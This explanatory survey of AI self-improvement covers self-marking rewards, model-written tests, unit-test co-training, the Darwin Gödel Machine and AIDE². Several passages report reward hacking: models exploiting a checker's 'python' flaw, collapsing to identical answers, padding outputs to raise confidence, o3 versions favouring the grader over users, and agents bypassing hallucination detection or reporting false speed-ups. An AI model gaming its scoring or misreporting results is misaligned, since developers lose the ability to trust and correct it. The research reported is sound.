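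| Marker's mistakes | Right at first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 69% | 95% | 99% |
| Random | 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| Consistent | 20% | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Consistent | 1% | 8% | 8% | 7% |

Even the model that starts at 1% accuracy does well if the marker's mistakes are random. If they are consistent, all the improvement comes in the first round. After that, the marker accepts all the remaining wrong answers but rejects a tenth of the right ones, so accuracy slips slightly. A model that marks its own work is likely to make consistent mistakes, since the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make the answer look right.

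Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and similarly concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

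Real markers can be much less accurate than the one in the example. In one of these studies, a language model marking competition mathematics answers passed 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. At those rates, if a model was right 20% of the time, 38% of the answers it kept would be right. Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study, nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

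### When marks rise and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority vote. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers. But when it was trained on a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward rose sharply.

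The collapsed model wrote a string of essentially random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. This earned nearly full marks because the reward depends only on agreement with the majority, and identical answers always agree. Giving one answer to everything is also easier than solving the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to hold back 1% of the problems with their answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked, although this brings back a small outside check. Another was to train only on the third of the problems on which the model's votes agreed most. They also had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels fixed, which made training much more stable. The model did about as well as it had with constantly updated votes, so little of the gain in this experiment depended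 on the model producing better labels as it improved.

Intuitor gave the opposite result. When the original model scored confidence throughout training, the trained model learned by about step 100 to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the current model did the scoring. The results may differ because a fixed list of answers can't reward anything new, while a fixed scoring model gives a high score to any text that produces high confidence. But Gupta and Joshi report that in longer runs by other researchers, confidence rewards collapsed even with the current model scoring.

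The same happened with other kinds of self-marking. In one study, training on a large set of problems eventually collapsed with every reward that came from the model itself, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. R-Zero's labels also became less accurate from round to round. Small sets of questions are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 AIME questions, it soon gave consistent answers to nearly all of them, and training had almost no further effect.

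Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The first comes from chance, because the most common answer in a small sample may differ from the one in a very large sample. The second occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong even in a very large sample. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues conclude that this second kind of error is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

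A little outside information can help a model label its own training data. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes with every round, and uses an outside tool to check answers before they become labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team accepted majority answers only if they passed a proof check in Lean, and its three models did about as well as when trained on the correct answers. One averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on the correct answers. Another team prevented collapse by obtaining correct answers for 20% of its problems, but this worked only when it chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

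### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise even when the marks used to train it are uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 24 points when they rewarded wrong answers and by 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

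Random marks contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, though nothing runs the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, it wrote code in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, and its accuracy rose as it used code more often.

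A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability in one step. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often. Clipping cuts short some of the rises for unlikely tokens but none for very likely ones, so on balance training strengthens the model's existing habits.

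Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training makes Qwen models recall answers they have memorised. There is some evidence for memorisation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

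Prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards then sometimes reinforce.

These results weaken many earlier claims about self-marking, because the best-known experiments with majority votes used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500 or the 2024 AIME. Without a comparison run trained on random rewards, we can't tell how much of a gain came from the votes. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that training should at least beat giving the original model a good prompt, which takes almost no effort.

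Some of the evidence still holds, because random rewards don't seem to help Llama models, while majority voting raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. In the Intuitor experiments, random rewards caused a collapse, while using the model's confidence as the reward gave steady gains.

### Tasks without a right answer

Voting helps little with a letter or a story, because no two responses are the same. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with R-Zero, replaces marking with hints. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. Another, the generator, responds once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the response it wrote with the hint, so that it eventually writes that way without one.

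The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original response. It is the average over that response's tokens of

log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint).

If the hint lowers a token's probability from 50% to 40%, that token contributes 0.22. Huang and colleagues reason that a hint has a large effect only when the request is hard and the hint contains something the generator was missing. But a misleading hint could also make the original response look unlikely, and the procedure doesn't check whether the second response is better. Their mathematical guarantee relies on the assumption that the second response is usually better. As a precaution, they train the generator only on the half of the pairs with the smallest effects.

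After two rounds of G-Zero, the average score rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the seven scores in that average come from a single test of instruction following. G-Zero is meant for open-ended requests, where Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 24.1% to 27.9% but Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. G-Zero seems to avoid the damage that R-Zero did to these models' other skills, though its gains are small.

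*CROSSFEED* (Lin and Lee, 2026) applies self-marking to models that can both interpret and produce sound. The model writes some lines of speech or a description of a scene, generates the audio, and then writes and answers questions about it. A question stays in the training data only if the model's repeated answers mostly agree. The model also rates its recordings and learns to prefer the higher-rated ones.

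Marking generated audio has an advantage over marking text, because the model starts with a description of what the recording should contain. To check generated speech, it can transcribe the recording and compare the result with the original script. It can also change a description slightly, for instance by swapping the order of two sounds, generate a new recording from it, and train on that recording as a poor match for the old description.

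One round raised UNISON's average accuracy on listening tests from 66.7% to 69.1% and Audex-2B's from 59.4% to 63.4%. Both models also made fewer word errors when generating speech. Lin and Lee kept only half of each change to the weights to protect existing skills. With the full change, UNISON's listening score fell to 66.1%, slightly below its original score.

Audex-2B didn't learn to control how long a sound lasts. Its duration errors were larger than if it had produced only silence, and they grew slightly after training. Lin and Lee conclude that their method can only refine abilities a model already has to some degree. They leave repeated rounds to future work.

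### Judging research proposals

A model that improves AI research would have to judge which ideas are worth trying. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and would do at least as well as the best model about one time in 25.

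When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. But if their labels are roughly right, a developer would gain little by training a model on its own choices. For example, if 20% of proposals were good, and a model passed 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, only 27% of the proposals it passed would be good.

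### Learning what the grader wants

Training on marks may also change what a model aims for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

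That is a single run of one model, and the study concerns reinforcement learning in general, not self-marking. The tendency would be harder to notice in a model that marks its own work. When a separate grader rewards something that users don't want, a developer can compare the marks with users' opinions, but a self-marking loop that runs without people produces no opinions to compare.

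## Can a model write the tests that measure it?

Models can write tests that often rank other models in roughly the same order as human-written tests do. But a model tends to score too well on a test it wrote, largely because its mistakes end up in the answer key. Model-written tests can also guide training, where a wrong test may reward a wrong answer.

### Two uses for a test

Developers can use a test to measure how good a model is or to decide what the model learns from. A few bad questions among several hundred do limited harm to a measurement, but they can do much more harm in training, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, including answers that exploit a flaw in the test.

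A test used to improve a model becomes a poor measure of that model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which gets half of all possible questions right, and keeps the one that scores highest on a 100-question test. By luck alone, the winner will average about 59% on the test but only 50% on new questions. Training directly on the test distorts the score further, because the model can learn the answers.

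Some designs for self-improving systems use automatic evaluation both to measure a model's progress and to steer its training. Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation layer of this kind because fixed benchmarks go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up. A developer of such a system would still need a held-out test to tell whether the model was getting better at anything besides the system's own tests.

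### An early set of model-written questions

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an influential early attempt to automate test writing. One of its datasets, from Anthropic, has 24,500 multiple-choice questions about 16 traits, such as a desire for power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions. Models wrote the rest, and crowd workers checked a sample.

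One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as a sign of power-seeking.

*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a project from a 2024 research training programme, found that human-written and model-written questions often gave different results even though they covered the same traits. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 traits, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

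The human-written questions weren't necessarily better. Both sets contained errors such as missing answer choices and wrong answer keys. When GPT-4o mini rated the questions out of ten, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. A newer model wrote replacement questions that reduced the gap in results to 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers gave it topics from the human-written set. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from differences in the questions' topics. Even well-written questions can measure something different from what the developer intended.

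### From documents to an exam

Later systems often start from documents, which supply answers that the model doesn't have to know. *YourBench* (2025), whose software Hugging Face hosts, describes a typical process:

1. Software converts the documents to plain text and splits them into passages. A model also summarises each document.
2. Several different models read each passage with the summary and write questions, answers and supporting quotations.
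3. The software compares each quotation with the passage and discards questions whose quotations don't match closely enough.
4. It groups near-identical questions, keeps one from each group and gives it more weight if the group was large.
5. The models under test answer the questions. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, while a panel of models compares longer ones.

Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions, with three people rating each. They judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, at 96%, but its questions covered a narrow range.

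YourBench also made new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, using a few Wikipedia pages for each, at a total cost of less than $15. The new questions were harder, but ranking the models by their average score across all seven subjects gave the same order as the original questions.

The match was much weaker for individual subjects. Across 56 model-subject pairs, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A developer could probably use such a test to choose the best model overall, but not to find out whether a model is weaker in anatomy than in astronomy.

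Other comparisons give mixed results. According to *SHELF* (2026), Majurski and Matuszek found that model-written tests based on real documents can reproduce human-made rankings, while Gill and colleagues found that model-written reading tests were valid but easier than the originals. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five models that looked up documents before answering. Human-written and model-written tests ranked them quite differently, and on some measures the order was partly reversed.

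*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The tests preserved an established ranking of models much better in some subjects than in others. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those written by a Qwen model. Models that had more questions rejected also wrote worse ones among those that passed, in that they didn't separate strong models from weak ones as well. Some tests therefore look hard because their questions are ambiguous or their answer keys are wrong.

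The correlation between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them was only about 0.37, so a developer can't assume that a model with better test scores will write better tests.

### Which parts of a document get questions

An exam can leave out much of its source material even if every question is valid. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined this by having Qwen models write thousands of questions and other requests about three collections of documents. Another model then identified the text that supported the answer to each one.

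The requests eventually covered between 75% and 94% of the text, so the models used more than the most conspicuous parts. But they covered most of that text early, then kept returning to the same passages and never used others. Five types of prompt, including requests for factual questions, summaries and creative tasks, often led the models to the same passages. For a typical pair of prompts, the text used by both made up 55% to 68% of all the text used by either in one collection, and about 39% to 46% in the other two.

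Presentation also affected which paragraphs the questions covered. When the researchers put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above short, inconspicuous paragraphs, the share of questions about those paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%.

Leftover web code had a larger effect. When Alimaskina and colleagues scattered a fragment of it through the documents, more than three-quarters of the questions from some combinations of model and prompt were based on the fragment. A developer who scrapes web pages without cleaning them properly could get a test with many questions about menus and page identifiers.

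These questions were for training data, but writing an exam requires the same choice. An exam of a few hundred questions might be even more uneven, because it would end long before coverage levelled off. Assigning a sentence to each question reduces the problem, because the software then determines what the exam covers.

### Tests of behaviour

Knowledge questions can't show how a model behaves in a long conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates tests of behaviour from a researcher's description. One model works out what the behaviour would look like and invents scenarios that might provoke it. Another acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

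Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand to check the judge, Claude Opus 4.1. Its ranking of the conversations was similar to theirs, with a correlation of 0.86. They had refined its instructions partly by studying its mistakes, so the correlation may be somewhat inflated.

The researchers also tested whether Bloom could detect known behaviour. They gave models secret instructions to show one of ten quirks, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a judge, because they knew which models had the instructions.

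But the results depend on which models run the test. For one quirk, becoming steadily peppier, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but by about 6 when Opus 4.1 did. A low score can mean that the model under test rarely behaves that way or that the model acting out the scenarios failed to provoke it. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the full settings with any Bloom score.

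Human checks of model-written tests are often small. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) had one person rate 50 model-written tasks for AI agents. That person's ratings correlated with those of three model judges at 0.32 to 0.67, depending on the judge and which quality they rated.

### Why a test favours its author

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much seven models gained from taking tests they had written themselves. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, so that scores on hard and easy tests could be compared. On average, this relative score was higher on a model's own test than on a human-made one, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own test.

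Three further experiments each isolated one possible cause of the bias. In the first, the model only reworded human-written questions. In the second, it chose the questions, but a stronger model reworded and answered them. In the third, it wrote only the answer key for human-written questions. Wrong answers in the key accounted for about 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of questions accounted for 18% and 11%, and the wording accounted for the rest.

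When a model writes the answer key, its errors in the key can raise its own score, because it is likely to make the same mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first writes the key, gets 20 entries wrong, and repeats all 20 mistakes on the test, so it scores 100%. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's and never match the key, it scores 64%, because it also loses marks where it is right and the key is wrong.

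The bias can change which model ranks first. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text scored the translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best. Ties are common, so all the averages are below 2.

| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT | Test by Claude |
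|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Part of this advantage came from models scoring their own tests, but a smaller bias remained when a separate program scored the translations. When the models had to supply a translation at the same time as they wrote a text, they also wrote texts that were easier for them to translate, which suggests that they avoided sentences they couldn't handle.

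Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models are relatively weak and tend to repeat themselves. In widely used languages, all three models translate almost perfectly, so any bias is hard to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that models from the same company as the model that wrote the test usually had a modest advantage. This may be because their checks removed many questions with wrong answer keys, which Yuan and colleagues found cause most of the bias.

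### Questions the author can't answer

A developer needs hard questions to measure a strong model, but a model's own answer key becomes less reliable as the questions get harder, as happened with R-Zero's labels. Discarding the questions that the model answers with low confidence makes the key more accurate but also removes many of the hardest questions.

The model can avoid this by starting from the answer. For example, it could choose the numbers 2, 7 and −4 and multiply out (*x* − 2)(*x* − 7)(*x* + 4) to get

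*x*³ − 5*x*² − 22*x* + 56 = 0.

A model can write an equation by choosing three solutions and multiplying the corresponding factors. This takes a few routine steps, while someone who sees only the equation has to search for the solutions. The model knows them because it chose them, even if it couldn't have found them from the equation. Planting a bug in working software works the same way.

Documents and program runs can also supply the answers, as in SPICE and Absolute Zero. Tests can also use invented facts. According to *SHELF*, the system PhantomWiki generates a new, factually consistent collection of documents on demand, so no model can have memorised its contents.

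All these methods limit what the test can cover. Nobody can start from the answer to an open scientific question, and scores on a test made only of problems that are easy to build from their answers may be a poor measure of how well a model solves other kinds of problem.

### Unit tests as a training signal

Programming partly avoids the difficulty, because a model can often write a useful test without solving the whole problem. A unit test gives a program an input and checks whether it produces the expected output. To test a program that finds the shortest route through any network, a model could define a three-point network and work out the shortest route itself.

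Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and unit tests, using a method called CURE. For each of 4,500 programming problems, the model writes 16 programs and 16 unit tests, and software runs every program against every test. The problems also come with trusted tests. A program earns more reward for each of these it passes, but it counts as correct only if it passes them all.

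If every correct program passes a model-written test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the test instead loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose six programs are correct and ten are wrong. A test that all six correct programs pass and seven wrong ones fail scores 7. A trivial test that every program passes scores 0. A test that one correct program fails and three wrong ones pass scores −3.

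The table shows averages over five programming benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models. In the last column, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and submits the program that passes the most tests.

| Model | Correct unit tests | Problems solved, one program | Problems solved, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, before | 27.3% | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion weights, after | 60.0% | 34.5% | 45.8% |
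| 14 billion weights, before | 40.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| 14 billion weights, after | 82.9% | 42.1% | 53.8% |

Test writing improved far more than programming did. The better tests also help other models. When tests were used to choose among programs written by GPT-4o mini, those from a version of CURE with 4 billion weights picked better programs than GPT-4o mini's own tests did, raising accuracy by an average of 5.5 points.

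Even before training, choosing by tests helped the larger model, although most of its tests were wrong. Wang and colleagues' analysis explains how this is possible. Let *p* be the share of tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is then

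*μ* = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *μ* is positive, running enough tests will almost always put the correct program ahead. In one CURE experiment, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was 9.1%. At those rates, *μ* is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is right. Wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests because the program's error has to match the test's, and there are many possible errors.

They match much more often when the output is only yes or no. If a wrong program gives the wrong answer to half of all inputs, *a* and *b* are both 50%, and *μ* is positive only when more than half of the tests are right. If fewer than half are right, running more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

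A shared misunderstanding has the same effect. Suppose a problem asks for the number of days from 3 to 7 March, including both dates. The right answer is 5, but a model that overlooks the word "including" may write a test that expects 4. That test passes programs with the same mistake and fails correct ones. If it is then used to guide training, the model learns to make the mistake more consistently. The formula doesn't capture this well because it assumes that errors in programs and tests are independent.

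CURE limits this risk by using trusted tests. Wang and colleagues say the method needs no "ground-truth code", which is accurate because it uses no reference solutions, but the trusted tests still provide an outside check. They also trained a larger model using only the trained 4-billion-weight model's tests as the reward, and it improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The smaller model had learned from trusted tests, so the outside check came earlier. Wang and colleagues leave training without any trusted tests to future work.

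Other researchers make the two roles compete. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that expose bugs in a second model's code, while the second learns to write code that passes them. A Qwen model with about 3 billion weights trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

### Making a self-written test credible

An answer key is more convincing if it comes from a document, a program run or an expert than if it depends only on the model that wrote the questions. Where none of these sources is available, several models can check one another. In Silencer, models reword each other's questions and compare answers before settling on the key, and the final test gives less weight to question-writing models whose results disagree with the rest. These steps raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833, but they can't remove mistakes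 that all the models share.

The test questions and close copies of them also have to stay out of the training data. This is difficult if the same model writes both the test and the training problems, because it may use the same passages for both. Using new documents helps. YourBench collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, which models trained before then could not have seen. That protection ends once a developer trains on the documents.

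The remaining check is to compare a test's results with evidence that the model that wrote the test didn't produce. *EvalBuilder* (2026) gives an AI agent some models' scores on an established programming benchmark and asks it to build a smaller test that reproduces them. The evaluation then includes models whose scores the agent never saw. Otherwise, an agent could do well by choosing tasks that happen to rank the known models correctly but fail to rank new ones correctly.

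*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at Meta, where agents build programming tests from the company's own code. The software runs models whose relative strength is already known, and the agent revises any test that doesn't rank them correctly. To try out the checks, the team gave them a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken marking programs, and the checks rejected all six. When the team shuffled the models' labels so that there was no true order, at most 1.4% of simulated tests passed.

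Shahidi and colleagues stress that passing these checks doesn't prove a test valid, and they have people review what the agents can't repair. A test might rank known models correctly by measuring something that only correlates with programming skill, such as following formatting instructions. Ranking known models correctly also doesn't show whether the test will work for a model stronger than any of them.

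AI agents working alone have trouble making tests hard enough for current agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had AI agents build benchmarks of research tasks that take hours to complete. Without human direction, they produced benchmarks on which current agents already scored close to the maximum, leaving little room to measure improvement. The benchmarks were hard enough only when people specified both what to build and how to build it.

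## Does an improved model get better at producing the next improvement?

Improvement is recursive only if the improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. A model can gain from a training loop without getting better at running it. For example, a model that trains on its own checked solutions gets better at mathematics, but people still choose the problems, the training method and the tests. Experiments with AI agents give limited evidence of recursive improvement, and there is no convincing public evidence of gains that keep growing by themselves. AI companies also report that their models speed up research, but people still take part in that research.

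### Gains that shrink, stay level or grow

Suppose we measure an ability on a scale with no upper limit, like a chess rating, and the first round of a loop adds 10 points. The table shows what happens if each later gain is half the size of the previous one, the same size, or 20% larger.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total after 10 rounds |
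|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 20 |
| The same | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20% larger | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 260 |

If each gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 20 points, however long the loop runs. EvoTD's gains of 3.2, 1.7 and 1.2 points were closest to this pattern.

The size of each round's gain doesn't measure how good a model is at finding improvements, because improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose each version is 20% better at finding improvements than the one before, but each improvement is 50% harder to find than the last. The gains then shrink by a fifth every round (1.2/1.5 = 0.8). Conversely, gains can grow without the models getting better at finding improvements if a developer spends more money on each round.

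A direct test would have an early version and a late version of a model each try to improve the same third system with the same computing budget, then score the results on hidden tests. If, over repeated runs, the early version raises the third system's score from 20% to 30% and the late version raises it to 35%, the late version is the better improver. Repeating the test over several generations would show whether the ability keeps growing. The experiments that varied the size of the model rewriting web pages were a rough version of this test, and larger models produced barely better training text.

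Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, similarly distinguishes lasting improvement, a loop that runs by itself within fixed limits, and a new version that is better at making further improvements. It concludes that the first two exist but there isn't enough public evidence of the third.

A model can also help improve its own training process without making it much faster. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google system that runs on Gemini models, made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Even if every round cut another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

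### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system improves a coding agent by changing only the code around its language model, which includes the agent's tools, instructions and way of tackling a task. The run starts with one simple agent and lasts 80 rounds. In each round, software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. Any new version that can still edit software joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

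The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The second gain is nearly a third smaller, probably because the search favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

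Zhang and colleagues also tested each best agent on the benchmark it had not trained on, and with different language models.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The first two rows are held-out tests. They show that some of the changes were useful for programming in general. But the agent from the Polyglot search gained much less on SWE-bench than the agent that had trained on that benchmark.

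Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better improvers by running a version in which the first agent made all the changes. This version's gains tapered off quickly. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, it reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, 11 points below the version in which the improver also improved.

This is fairly direct evidence that the evolved agents were better at improving agents than the first one was. It doesn't show that each generation was a better improver than its predecessor, or that the gains grew. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because a single useful discovery can lead to many later ones. One run takes about two weeks, so repeating the comparison is slow.

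The experiment relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at rewriting itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score and its potential to produce better successors do not match well. The original run also contains signs of this, since two versions in the best agent's line of descent scored lower than their parents.

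*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* describes a similar system from the same year, built in the hope that gains in coding ability would compound. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter the rules for choosing agents from the archive, which people had written. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can change more of the loop, including the procedure they use to modify themselves.

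But the language model stayed the same throughout the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, and Zhang and colleagues say this limits what the system can achieve. They suggest a future version could improve the model itself by rewriting its own training program, but they didn't try this because of the cost.

### Eight days of AIDE²

The company Weco ran a similar experiment in July 2026. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that carries out research tasks, such as training models and speeding up programs for graphics processors. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the search, the resulting agent beat a version that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand over two years.

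Weco ranks self-improving systems by level. At Level 0, an AI can run the improvement loop, but people improve the system faster. At Level 1, running the loop is a better use of resources than human development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget.

Weco claims only Level 1. It tested for Level 2 by making later versions of its agent the outer agent. They reached their best result sooner than earlier versions did, which would save a developer computing time, but the result was no better. There may be a limit to how much the code around a language model can improve an agent while the model itself stays the same.

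These are Weco's own results, and other teams have not yet reproduced them widely. The result on unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence that AIDE² improved the agent. The Level 2 test is more informative about recursion. In that test, the improver became faster but reached the same maximum performance.

### Agents that improve the score instead

A loop that selects for high scores will also select for ways to get them without doing anything useful. This happened as early as 1981 in EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that wrote and revised its own rules. Huxiu describes one rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. That rule's rating rose almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing important.

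Modern agents have done similar things. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal was to reduce hallucinations (false statements by the model), it sometimes bypassed the software that detected them. Early versions of AIDE²'s agent reported many false speed-ups on programs for graphics processors. In response, Weco hid from the agents the scores that decided which versions survived, fixed the computing budget for each evaluation, and used tasks from several fields. According to Huxiu, these changes reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

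Exploiting a flaw in the scoring matters more in a recursive loop than in a single round of training. An agent that gets a high score this way becomes the starting point for later versions, which inherit the exploit.

### How AI helps Anthropic and OpenAI with research

AI companies' own evidence is about a wider loop, in which a model helps people build the next model. For example, if Claude fixes a fault in Anthropic's training software, the next Claude can benefit even if people wrote all its training data.

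Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers have to check this code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

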